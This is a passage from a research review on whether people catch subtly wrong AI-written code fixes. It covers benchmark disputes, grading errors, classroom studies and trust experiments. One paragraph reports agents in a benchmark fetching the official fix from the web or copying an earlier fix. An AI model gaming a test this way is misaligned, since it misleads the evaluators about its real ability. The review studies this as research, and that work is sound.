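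The paper also argues that judging whether such a patch is fully correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. Wheeler quotes this argument at length in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Each attempt cost only two or three dollars to generate and check automatically, so reviewers could end up spending most of their time rejecting code. The argument is convincing for missed routes, since someone who can rule them all out could probably have written the fix. It is less convincing for the path check, because one well-chosen file name is enough to show that the check is wrong. The claim remains an opinion because FLAWED did not time any reviewers.

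### Trail of Bits' reply

In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a reply under the title *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It objected to four choices behind the 26% figure:

- The researchers picked vulnerabilities with difficult fixes, so the average depends heavily on which ones made the list.
- Two of the nine sets of instructions told the model to apply the wrong fix. They account for 22% of the data.
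- One of the three arrangements, with 36% of the data, didn't let the model build or run the code.
- ChatGPT ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude at high effort. These were the default settings, and neither was the maximum.

Trail of Bits then reanalysed the published data, excluding trials with deliberately wrong instructions, trials with no testing, and trials in which the model had consulted the official fix. This left 3,067 patches, about half of those scored. Of these, 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability.

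The two percentages differ in what they count as success as well as in which patches they include.

| | 1Password's 26.0% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080, under all conditions | 3,067, with testing allowed and no instruction to apply a wrong fix |
| What counts as success | The vulnerability is gone and nothing else is harmed | The supplied exploit no longer works |
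| Who or what decides | The two models, with their grades averaged | Recorded test results |

The path check above, tested against `../../etc/passwd`, would count as a success by Trail of Bits' measure and a failure by 1Password's. Trail of Bits says that blocking the exploit does not prove the repair is complete, and Wheeler calls the 86% "far too generous" as a measure of correct fixes. The 26.0% is too strict, because it reflects both the model's ability and how often the researchers chose to mislead it. Real bug reports contain wrong diagnoses, so including some is reasonable, but nobody knows whether 22% is a realistic share.

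The true rate for complete repairs under reasonable conditions probably lies between the two. Pogorelec's article covers a Northwestern University study of other bugs, in which about two-thirds of the patches that stopped a crash also passed the maintainers' tests. If the same proportion held here, the 86% would fall to about 58%. That is a rough guess and perhaps optimistic, since 1Password chose its vulnerabilities for their difficulty.

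Trail of Bits also found a contradiction in the instructions. Models given a sample exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the grader then checked routes the exploit never touched, so a model could follow its instructions exactly and still fail.

For a human comparison, Trail of Bits looked up the first fixes that its clients' developers had submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026. Its engineers judged 283 of these fixes (12.5%) incomplete, even though the developers maintained the software, had detailed reports and knew that experts would check their work. This rate isn't comparable with FLAWED's 53.9%, because the clients' vulnerabilities were not chosen for their difficulty.

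Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits runs the patching programme Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and the FLAWED paper criticises two of its patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that all the paper's authors, like Hussain, had previously worked at Trail of Bits. Hussain criticises the paper's scholarship, saying that it claims very little earlier work exists, leaves out obvious examples, and uses "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry.

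1Password updated its account in October 2026 and kept the 26.0% figure. The company says the test conditions were meant to model constraints developers plausibly face, and acknowledges feedback that the conditions may have held the models back.

### How graders get patches wrong

The models in FLAWED graded their own patches and each other's. On a sample that people also reviewed, the automatic grade matched the human one 65.9% of the time. These grades matched more often on whether the original bug was gone (87.7%) than on whether the patch had introduced new ones (70.5%). The two models' grades differed on about 36.8% of the patches.

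Some grading mistakes made the patches look better than they were. Graders used the maintainers' fix as the standard, and for Copy Fail that was the first repair, which contained an off-by-one error. They noticed the error in only 24 of the 248 patches that repeated it. They also passed many Chrome patches that still had the use-after-free in a callback. Other mistakes made patches look worse. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ patches penalised a change in behaviour that the fix was supposed to make.

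The Copy Fail mistake alone can't have changed the headline figure of 26.0% much. Even if the graders had called all 224 unnoticed patches fully successful, reclassifying them would lower the figure by less than four percentage points. The combined effect of all the grading errors is harder to estimate, because some raise the figure and others lower it.

FLAWED is not alone in this. Many security benchmarks check only whether the sample attack still crashes the program. The Northwestern team collected 112 bugs from 84 projects and also ran the tests that maintainers had added with the real fix. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. Pogorelec reports that the team considers a patch that only blocks the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it suggests that the problem is solved. That goes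 too far when attackers are already using the known exploit, since blocking it gives defenders time, but the team is right to warn about what happens once the bug report is closed and nobody looks again.

Benchmarks can also leak their answers. One agent in the Northwestern tests fetched the official fix from the web within its first four actions, and another copied an earlier, related fix from the project's history almost line for line. *CVE-Bench*, a test of agents on real vulnerabilities, limits them to a few basic tools, partly for this reason. A copied fix may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new bug.

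Tests can also be too strict. In May 2026 *CVE-Bench* corrected five security tests that had rejected valid alternative fixes, and the models' scores rose by three to seven points. The Northwestern team saw a correct patch fail because the agent's own new test conflicted with the maintainers' test file. Telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. The team also checked 13 existing benchmarks and datasets for nine weaknesses, and all five built for agents had at least one.

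PatchBench was more careful in countering memorised fixes and checking that each patch made a real repair and preserved the program's functions. According to Wheeler, the best agent solved 59% of its 213 C and C++ tasks. Every agent failed the same 67 tasks. These percentages change with each generation of models, but the kinds of error will probably persist.

Like the disputed Django labels, such faults would also distort human reviewers' scores. Under FLAWED's answer key for Copy Fail, a kernel developer who spotted the off-by-one error and rejected the patch would have lost a point.

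### What reviewers find in ordinary code review

In studies of everyday code review, most of what reviewers notice is not the kind of error described here. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. About three-quarters did not affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change, for example through poor names or confusing structure. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, classified more than 1,400 changes to code under review in two projects and found almost the same split, 75 to 25.

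A subtly wrong fix is a functional error, and these were the smaller group of defects. A reviewer can leave many useful comments on names and structure and still approve such a fix. However, both studies counted only the defects that reviewers found, not the ones they missed. Functional errors may be a small share of the count because reviewers miss them, or because programmers and tests had removed most of them before review.

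In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) had 32 professionals and 42 advanced students look for faults by reading code or by testing it in one of two ways. The researchers knew which faults the programs contained, so they could count misses. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing. Reading was also the best method for finding interface faults, which arise where one part of a program passes data to another. However, these programs were short enough for participants to read in full, while someone reviewing a diff usually sees only one side of the connection. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that reviewers struggle with distant code.

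The closest thing to a record of human misses in machine-assisted patches comes from the Patch the Planet programme. In October 2026, Trail of Bits re-examined every patch that its engineers had written for the programme with the help of OpenAI's coding agent and that outside maintainers had merged. Among more than 130 patches, it confirmed 21 regressions, meaning new defects in something that had worked before. Sixteen broke a function of the software, four affected building or testing it, and one slowed it down. None weakened a security protection.

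All 21 had got past a security engineer and a maintainer who knew the project, which suggests that combining the two kinds of expertise doesn't stop every unintended change. Finding them afterwards was also laborious. AI agents proposed 58 candidates in a single run, and engineers checked each one. Trail of Bits did not report how many faulty patches the same people had stopped before merging, so the 21 misses don't give a detection rate. A few experiments on security fixes have measured detection rates.

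## Classroom studies: students and beginners with incorrect AI code

Beginners probably gain at least as much speed and output from AI coding assistants as experienced programmers do, despite a common claim that they accept more AI-written code and gain less from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites two earlier experiments in which less experienced developers benefited more from assistants than senior developers did. Classroom studies cover other gains, such as whether students produce a working program and what they learn. They offer less evidence on whether beginners miss more errors, which doesn't follow from accepting more code. Few of them ask students to judge a particular piece of code, and hardly any give beginners and experts the same task.

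### Early evidence on repair tools and Copilot

Doubts about beginners' use of machine-generated fixes predate chatbots. In *A Feasibility Study of Using Automated Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (2017), Yi, Ahmed and colleagues ran four repair tools on 661 faulty C programs by students at an Indian university. The tools fully repaired only 31% of the programs, so the researchers also accepted partial repairs. These make at least one failing test pass without breaking any that already passed, but a student who copies one unchanged still has a faulty program.

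In the next stage, 263 students each fixed a faulty program that someone else had written. The 123 who saw a suggested repair tended to take longer than the 140 who did not. By contrast, when 37 of the course's teaching assistants graded faulty programs, a suggested repair cut the average time per program from 174 seconds to 135. It made little difference to the marks, which changed by no more than two points out of 20 for 30 of the 43 programs.

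Yi and colleagues think the repairs fitted the tests too closely. An assistant could see from an odd condition that the loop was wrong and ignore the details, while a beginner took the details seriously. This is plausible, but students also had to produce a working program, while assistants only had to judge how far a program was from working. An assistant who had to finish the program might have slowed down too.

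In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first C++ course write a short program with ChatGPT and Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. The program had to report whether a list held more positive or more negative numbers. All but one student finished, though about half struggled. One started counting even and odd numbers by mistake, and Copilot completed nearly all of the wrong program. The student reread the task at least five times before noticing the mistake.

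Struggling students accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the other students. But only four of the ten struggling students had high rates, between 37% and 53%. The other six accepted between 17% and 31%, about the same as students who had no trouble, including the two with the most difficulties, who accepted 18% and 22%. These rates include both good and bad suggestions, so they don't measure how well students detected incorrect code. Prather and colleagues did see struggling students rework or delete more of what they had accepted, and overrate how well they had done.

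### Reading AI code and submitting it

Students need to be able to follow AI code to judge it by reading it. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* with 32 students who had finished one Python course. For each of five small problems, students read a description and wrote down what a correct function should return for three inputs. They then read a function from the language model Code Llama and wrote down what it would actually return. Half the functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs.

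One function was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. The faulty version did both and then reversed each word back. Given `abc` and `xya`, it should return `ayx` and `cba`, but it returns `xya` and `abc`.

Students got all three outputs right from the description in 95 of 160 cases, but from the code in only 52 (32.5%). In 55 of the 95 cases where they understood the description, they failed on the code. They did worse on faulty functions than on correct ones. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, because 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the intended output for a function that returned something else.

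Unfamiliar syntax is a simpler explanation for some of this gap. Eighteen students said the code used Python features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. A student who can't follow the code can only guess from the description. That guess will be right if the code is correct and wrong if it is faulty, so the gap would appear even if nobody trusted the model.

Predicting an output is also harder than noticing a fault. Sixteen students reported that a function looked wrong even though they couldn't work out what it returned, and ten of them could say where the problem was. The 32.5% therefore measures comprehension, and the same students might reject faulty code at a higher rate.

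Some students submit AI-generated code with little sign of having read it. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), Rahe and Maalej logged 37 introductory Java students in Hamburg during an exercise that the available chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, did poorly. Students had to make a given program crash in a particular way and then repair it. Only seven of the chatbot's 80 attempts at the first part were correct.

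Of the 37 students, 23 used the chatbot, and 17 of those asked it outright for a solution at least once. Of the submissions students made after the chatbot had generated code, 54.3% were that code with no meaningful change. Many students repeatedly submitted wrong code, asked the chatbot for a fix and submitted the result. Only two prompts in the experiment were requests to explain a generated answer that had turned out wrong.

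Students who appeared to over-trust the code may have just been testing it. Wrong submissions carried no penalty, and students could press a "Check" button as often as they liked, which immediately showed whether the code worked. A sensible student might therefore submit code without believing it was right.

Mistakes in machine-learning code are hard to spot quickly because they often make the results worse without causing an error. Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave eight students with some machine-learning background less than an hour to debug a script with ChatGPT's help. The script predicted whether people had high incomes, and the researchers had planted three problems in it. One was that it split the data into training and test sets without shuffling it first.

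The original script scored 0.16 on a standard measure of prediction quality, and the best possible score with that type of model was about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the script worse. Final scores correlated at 0.93 with scores on a five-question quiz taken beforehand, but had no clear relation to self-reported experience. With eight people, the true correlation with quiz scores could be anywhere from roughly 0.65 to 0.99. Still, the pattern fits the weak link between self-ratings and tested skill among Jørgensen's professionals.

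Students who asked ChatGPT specific questions generally did better than those who asked what was wrong and followed its suggestions. Those who followed its suggestions took bad advice more often, while those who asked specific questions were more likely to ignore good advice. Specific questions could also lead to mistakes, because ChatGPT readily supplied code to standardise the data even though this type of model doesn't need that step.

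### The bug-injection study

The largest of these studies, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), used wrong AI code as an exercise. It analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, where a session is one student's whole attempt at one task. The graded take-home lab had five tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in an array, and students had to solve two for credit. Students described the program they wanted in English, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. They could then edit the code or send another prompt.

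Models solve many beginners' tasks so reliably that students have little reason to check the code. The researchers therefore put a pipeline between the model and the student:

1. The model writes a program from the student's description, and the system runs it against hidden tests.
2. If the program fails, the student receives it unchanged. The description was often incomplete or wrong.
3. If the program passes, the same model gets it back with instructions to add a realistic bug, and writes five broken versions.
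4. The system takes the first version that compiles but fails the tests, and shows it to the student in place of the working program.
5. If no version qualifies, the student receives the working program. This happened about 7% of the time.

Because every working program went through the pipeline, students could rarely finish by prompting alone. The injected bugs were small. In the counting task, `count++` might become `count += 2`, so the program counts every negative number twice. In a binary addition task, the carry might start at 1 instead of 0.

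The table shows what students did when the first program they received in a session was faulty.

| | Fault arose from the prompt | Fault was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Student sent a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Success rate of those who edited | 63% | 92% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |
| Average number of test runs while editing | 2.15 | 1.51 |

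A 92% repair rate is high for beginners, but these students knew that something was wrong. At the start of the lab, they were warned that the model was likely to make mistakes and told to read its code carefully. They then saw a test fail when they ran the program. The study therefore measures how well students repair a flagged fault, not whether they would notice one without the kind of signal that someone reviewing a plausible patch lacks.

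The difference between the columns doesn't show that students are better at handling planted bugs, either. A planted bug is added to a correct program, so changing a few characters is often enough to fix it, while a program based on a misunderstood description may need rewriting. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't treat the difference as causal.

The result suggests that first-year students can read at least some AI code. Those who edited an injected bug ran their program only 1.5 times on average, which doesn't look like blind guessing. However, this was a take-home lab, so students could have pasted the code into another chatbot without it showing up in the platform's logs.

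### Why beginners miss errors

Beginners might let a wrong program through because they can't follow it, because they don't try, or because they have no incentive to try. The remedy depends on the cause, since higher stakes won't help beginners who can't read the code and another programming lesson won't help those who never look at it.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried to give participants a reason to check the AI's work and get them into the habit of doing so. They recruited marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience and showed them eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. Participants read a plain-language account of each analysis instead of the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best earned a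 $6 bonus on top of $8.

The ten participants in the first survey did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws serious enough to cause a bad business decision. Several flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. Five people noticed that the AI tested only $1,000 when asked to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200. Most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although considering holidays is basic marketing knowledge. Participants also caught stated mistakes more often than omissions, much as a code reviewer might question a wrong line in a diff but overlook a missing one.

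So motivation was not enough for these people. But everyone got the warnings and the chance of a bonus, so the survey can't show how much either helped. Every analysis also contained a flaw, so it is unknown how often the same people would have rejected a sound one.

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What an experiment could vary | Closest existing evidence |
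|---|---|---|
| Students can't read the code | The same fault in familiar and unfamiliar syntax | Many of Zi's students reported unfamiliar syntax, but the researchers didn't vary it for this purpose |
| Students don't try | Whether students must trace one input before accepting | Rahe and Maalej's logs show copying, but not what students read |
| Students have no incentive | The penalty for accepting wrong code | Virk and Liu offered everyone the same bonus |

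There are hints that inability isn't the only cause. In Hamburg, students who found the course easier tended to use a larger share of their prompts to ask for complete solutions, although this could be chance. For evidence on incentives, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower, which shows that cost affects how much people rely on AI. The study doesn't show that a higher cost makes them better at finding errors.

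### Learning less while finishing the task

A beginner who finishes a task with AI may still lose practice that would have made them a better reviewer later. Shen and Tamkin tested this in an experiment for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. Their 52 participants could already program, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

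Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which included questions on finding errors in code. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

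The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they reasonably suggest that people without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI also scored higher at every level of programming experience. A senior engineer reviewing a patch that uses an unfamiliar library may therefore lack the knowledge that matters most for the review, as a beginner would.

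Results varied widely within the AI group. The researchers sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
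| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants chose these approaches themselves, and those who learn well may also ask better questions, so the table doesn't establish which approach to recommend. They also received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, which encouraged delegation. The quiz came straight after the tasks and didn't ask anyone to accept or reject a patch. The experiment therefore didn't test whether weaker debugging leads to more missed errors in review, though that is a fair inference.

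Other studies have found similar effects. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and those who had reasoned more for themselves improved more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated pattern in learning experiments, in which AI raises immediate performance but leaves later unaided performance flat or lower. The size of the effect depends heavily on how people use the tool, and the paper doesn't treat the evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

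Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and argues that two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted output. The results suggest that in-person contests that ban AI favour programmers who use it to support their practice over those who use it to avoid practising. A student's completed assignments are similarly weak evidence that the student could spot a bug.

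Students may notice some of this themselves. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) surveyed students in data science courses over ten weeks. Satisfaction with language models stayed high, but the average rating of how much the models helped learning fell from 0.67 to 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 2. The surveys were small and anonymous, so the fall may only reflect a change in who answered.

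### Whether warnings and teaching help

Warnings and classroom demonstrations were not enough for many participants, though none of these studies properly tested whether they help. Zi and colleagues and Virk and Liu both warned their participants, who still missed many errors, but neither study had an unwarned group for comparison. In the C++ course that Prather and colleagues studied, the lecturer had used Copilot and ChatGPT in front of students from the start and frequently discussed the tools' wrong answers. About half the participants still struggled, but there was no comparison class.

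Clearer presentation may help people catch simple errors. In a second survey, Virk and Liu presented each analysis as a list of steps, and eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten before. When the list also gave alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. With groups this small, these differences could easily be due to chance.

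Bug injection is a more ambitious kind of training because students have to act on the warning. About 52% of the Auckland students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. Many of the 204 written reflections the researchers examined mentioned practice in debugging or understanding code. These are opinions about learning, though, and Pădurean and colleagues didn't test students' skills before and after the lab.

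They suggest comparing students who get injected bugs with students who don't, and testing both groups later on new problems. The later test should include both correct and faulty programs, because students who have practised on code that is almost always broken might just learn to reject more code, whether or not it is correct.

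## Rating and eye-tracking experiments: trust in human and machine repairs

Experiments on trust can compare students and professionals on the same code, which classroom studies rarely do. In the basic design, researchers tell one group that a person wrote a repair and another that a program did, then ask both how much they trust it. If the code is identical, any difference between the groups comes from the label or chance. The first three experiments below predate patches written by language models. The program in them was GenProg or its Java version, jGenProg, research tools that few programmers had used and whose repairs often looked odd.

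### Bill and GenProg

Ryan and colleagues (2019) ran the same experiment twice, first with 24 students and then with 24 professionals, nearly all of them US defence contractors. Everyone had at least four years of software development experience. The students had programmed for 6.3 years on average and the professionals for 16.1. Participants reviewed five repairs to C programs, with test results from before and after each repair. GenProg had produced all five repairs and all passed the tests, but half of each group were told that the author was a programmer named Bill.

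The experiment had two main outcomes, perceived trustworthiness and trust intention. For perceived trustworthiness, participants rated each repair from 1 to 7. Trust intention concerned the repairer, Bill or GenProg, and was measured before the first repair and after the last. For example, participants said whether they would give the repairer a critical task without being able to monitor it.

The students gave the repairs an average rating of 4.87 when they thought GenProg had written them and 3.44 when they thought Bill had. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 points. The author label had no significant effect on the professionals' ratings. But the two groups behaved alike on trust intention.

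| Trust in the repairer (1 to 5) | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Students, told Bill | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| Students, told GenProg | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| Professionals, told Bill | 3.38 | 1.83 |
| Professionals, told GenProg | 2.73 | 2.46 |

Both groups initially trusted Bill more than GenProg but lost much of that trust, while their trust in GenProg did not change significantly. Ryan and colleagues suggest that people expected Bill to write like a human and had few expectations of GenProg. Some participants may also have doubted that a person had written such strange code.

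The evidence that experience matters is therefore limited to one of the two outcomes, and it is weak. A significant result in one small group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ, and the researchers didn't test that difference directly. Only 12 people in each group saw each label. The professionals were also about 16 years older than the students, so any difference could be due to age rather than experience. The label didn't significantly affect whether participants in either group said they would use a repair.

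### Real human repairs

Since "Bill" wrote exactly like GenProg, the experiment couldn't show how programmers react to normal human repairs. *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) used real human repairs under Bill's name and real GenProg repairs under GenProg's. The study recruited 51 programmers with an average of 8.2 years' experience. The minimum experience is given as three years in the abstract but four in the methods section.

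This time participants favored the human repairs. They rated repairs under Bill's name 5.02 out of 7 for trustworthiness and GenProg's 3.95, and said they would use about 76% of Bill's repairs and 41% of GenProg's. Comments at the top of the code made no detectable difference. The researchers left one of the five repairs out of these results because everyone in one condition said they would use the human version. They did not compare participants by experience.

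Alarcon and colleagues describe the result as a bias against automated repair. But the repairs differed in both label and code, so participants may simply have preferred better code. Their written remarks are consistent with that. They made more negative remarks about GenProg's repairs than about Bill's, both on transparency (81 versus 53) and on expected performance (90 versus 42). Participants also trusted GenProg less before they had seen any code, as Ryan's participants did, which is better evidence of bias. However, the introduction presented Bill as an experienced programmer, which could also explain this difference.

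### Ten students and an eye tracker

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, so it can pick up changes in reviewing that ratings miss. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of ten students who had an average of 4.5 years' programming experience. Each student accepted or rejected six patches to jFreeChart, a Java program for drawing charts. People had written four of the patches, and a repair tool had written the other two. For each student, the researchers randomly labeled three patches as human-written and three as machine-written, regardless of their true source.

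The students accepted 60% of the patches labelled as machine-written and 52% of those labelled as human-written, and spent almost the same time on each, just under six minutes. With about 30 decisions per label, the eight-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way, so the study was too small to detect even a fairly large bias. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a bigger study by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often than human-labelled ones.

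The students' ratings depended on the question, which a single "trust score" would have hidden. They preferred the human-labelled patches for readability and style, but rated the machine-labelled ones higher for overall quality and were more willing to give a critical task to the machine.

Participants also seemed to look more at the program's own code when the label named a person, and more at the tests when it named a machine. If that difference is real, focusing on the tests is a poor strategy for catching wrong patches that already pass them. The paper reports that chance would produce such a result less than one time in twenty, but the main statistical test, as printed, corresponds to about one in five. This may be a misprint, but the finding needs repeating with more people.

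Bertram and colleagues also cite Ryan's experiment as showing that experts are less accepting of machine-generated patches. The professionals' results don't show this.

### When readers stop checking

Ryan's and Alarcon's teams both draw on the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed to explain how people respond to persuasion. According to this model, a reader can judge a patch heuristically, from surface cues such as neat formatting, passing tests or a respected author, or systematically, by working through what the code does. Readers avoid unnecessary effort, so they stop examining the patch once they are as confident as they feel they need to be.

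The faulty path check for uploaded archives has several such cues, and a reviewer who finds them sufficient will not consider neighbouring directories. The reviewer will start trying other file names only if something lowers their confidence or raises the level of confidence they require.

Some earlier experiments fit the model. In one described by Alarcon and colleagues, programmers trusted code less and decided sooner when it was hard to read or came from a less reputable source, even though the code ran without errors. When badly organised code came from a reputable source, they spent longer on it and ended up trusting it.

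The model is hard to test with review times alone, because a quick decision can count as heuristic and a slow one as systematic, whatever effect the label was predicted to have. Ryan's students, for example, became faster over the five repairs even though the repairs grew more complex. The researchers suggest that the students were relying more on shortcuts, but they may just have got used to the task. A proper test would measure how confident reviewers were and how confident they wanted to be, which none of these experiments did.

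The model also does not clearly predict whether experts catch more errors. Recognising familiar patterns gives experts better cues but may make them confident sooner.

### More time on code labelled as AI-written

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) updated the labelling design with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who averaged seven years of industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests. In two of the files, a label attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool. People had written all the code before October 2021. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

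The researchers measured fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Participants fixated longer on labelled code. The label added about five seconds to an average of 15 seconds for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short code. Saccade length did not change. Shorter saccades usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took longer but were no more thorough.

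That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers cite a study in which people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have been useful. They planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and included the supposed prompt, which 14 participants said they used in their review. Some kept looking back and forth between the prompt and the code, which takes time regardless of who wrote the code.

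In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect untidy code and checked its style, while those who trusted it less checked its logic. A subtly wrong fix is a logic error, so those who checked style might be more likely to miss one, though their eye movements showed no consistent difference.

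A laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024) gives some reason to think that labelling code as machine-written can help. Rahman and colleagues report that when the study's 28 participants knew a language model had written the code, they did more of some kinds of checking and repaired it better. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they were unreliable at recognising machine-written code without help, so the label gave them information they might not have worked out themselves. The book also warns that reviewers may stop noticing labels once nearly every change has one.

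### Urgency and the author's seniority

Labels can affect reviewing even when they don't mention a machine. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students patches for the six jFreeChart bugs that Bertram's students had reviewed. The students had six years' programming experience on average. The labels gave the bug's priority as high or low and described the author as either a senior developer at $100 an hour or a less experienced one at $40.

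| Label | Average time | Patches accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 449 s | 56% | 70% |
| Low priority | 406 s | 50% | 63% |
| Senior author | 429 s | 54% | 68% |
| Junior author | 420 s | 57% | 65% |

Only the time difference between high- and low-priority patches was statistically significant. The students also rated high-priority patches as better overall, although 68% said urgency didn't affect their decisions. The patch author's seniority changed where the students looked but not how well they did.

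The researchers had expected urgency to encourage shortcuts, yet students took longer over urgent patches. The heuristic-systematic model can account for this if an important bug makes people want to be surer before they decide. High priority may also have improved the students' accuracy, since a study of this size can't rule out a real difference of seven points. The paper should be read with some caution because its methods section includes a description of a different experiment, in which participants fixed bugs with a colleague or Copilot. It also cites Ryan's study as evidence of greater trust in human-written patches, although the students in that study rated the repairs higher when they believed a machine had written them.

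The seniority in this experiment was the author's, not the reviewer's. Neither of the 2026 eye-tracking experiments compared reviewers by experience, so the closest recent evidence comes from surveys. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how much they initially trusted pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% gave AI the lower rating, and experience did not predict who did. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones without further explanation, even when the automated tests passed. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 people gave the AI version a lower rating and 21 gave it a higher one. That gap did not reliably vary with review experience either. It may be exaggerated, because the AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation. Both surveys relied on self-reports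 and did not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### Why distrust is not detection

These experiments differ in what changed along with the label and in whether they scored errors.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What changed with the label | Detection of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 24 students, 24 professionals | Nothing else | Not measured; every repair passed its tests |
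| Alarcon and colleagues | 51 programmers | The code itself | Not measured; every repair passed its tests |
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Nothing else | Overall accuracy only |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Highlighting and a prompt | Faults planted but not scored |
| Yabesi and colleagues | 37 students | Nothing else | Overall accuracy only |

A lower rating for machine repairs can reflect either good or poor judgement. Alarcon's participants would have rejected about 59% of GenProg's repairs. If those repairs were correct, as the researchers intended, each rejection was a mistake. But the researchers acknowledge that some repairs may have overfitted the tests, and rejecting those would have been right. A label that makes people warier may also only raise their threshold for accepting a repair, without changing how well they tell correct repairs from wrong ones.

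Overall accuracy is more informative but still combines two rates: how often reviewers accept correct patches and how often they reject wrong ones. In both jFreeChart studies, accuracy differed from the acceptance rate, which can happen only if some of the patches were wrong. Neither paper reports how many were. If two of the six were wrong, the averages in Yabesi and colleagues' study would mean that students accepted roughly two-thirds of the correct patches and one-third of the wrong ones. Publishing the decisions for each patch would give the actual rates and show whether urgency improved detection or only made students more lenient.

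Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject correct and incorrect revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

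## Experiments with working developers: does experience protect?

Researchers have rarely given professionals with different amounts of experience the same correct and incorrect patches and counted how many they misjudged. The closest recent experiment, from 2026, used short checks on a function's result instead of patches, and the closest one with patches recruited only students. Neither found that experience helped. This is surprising, because there are good reasons to expect it to help, and developers' own accounts suggest that it does.

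### Why experience should help

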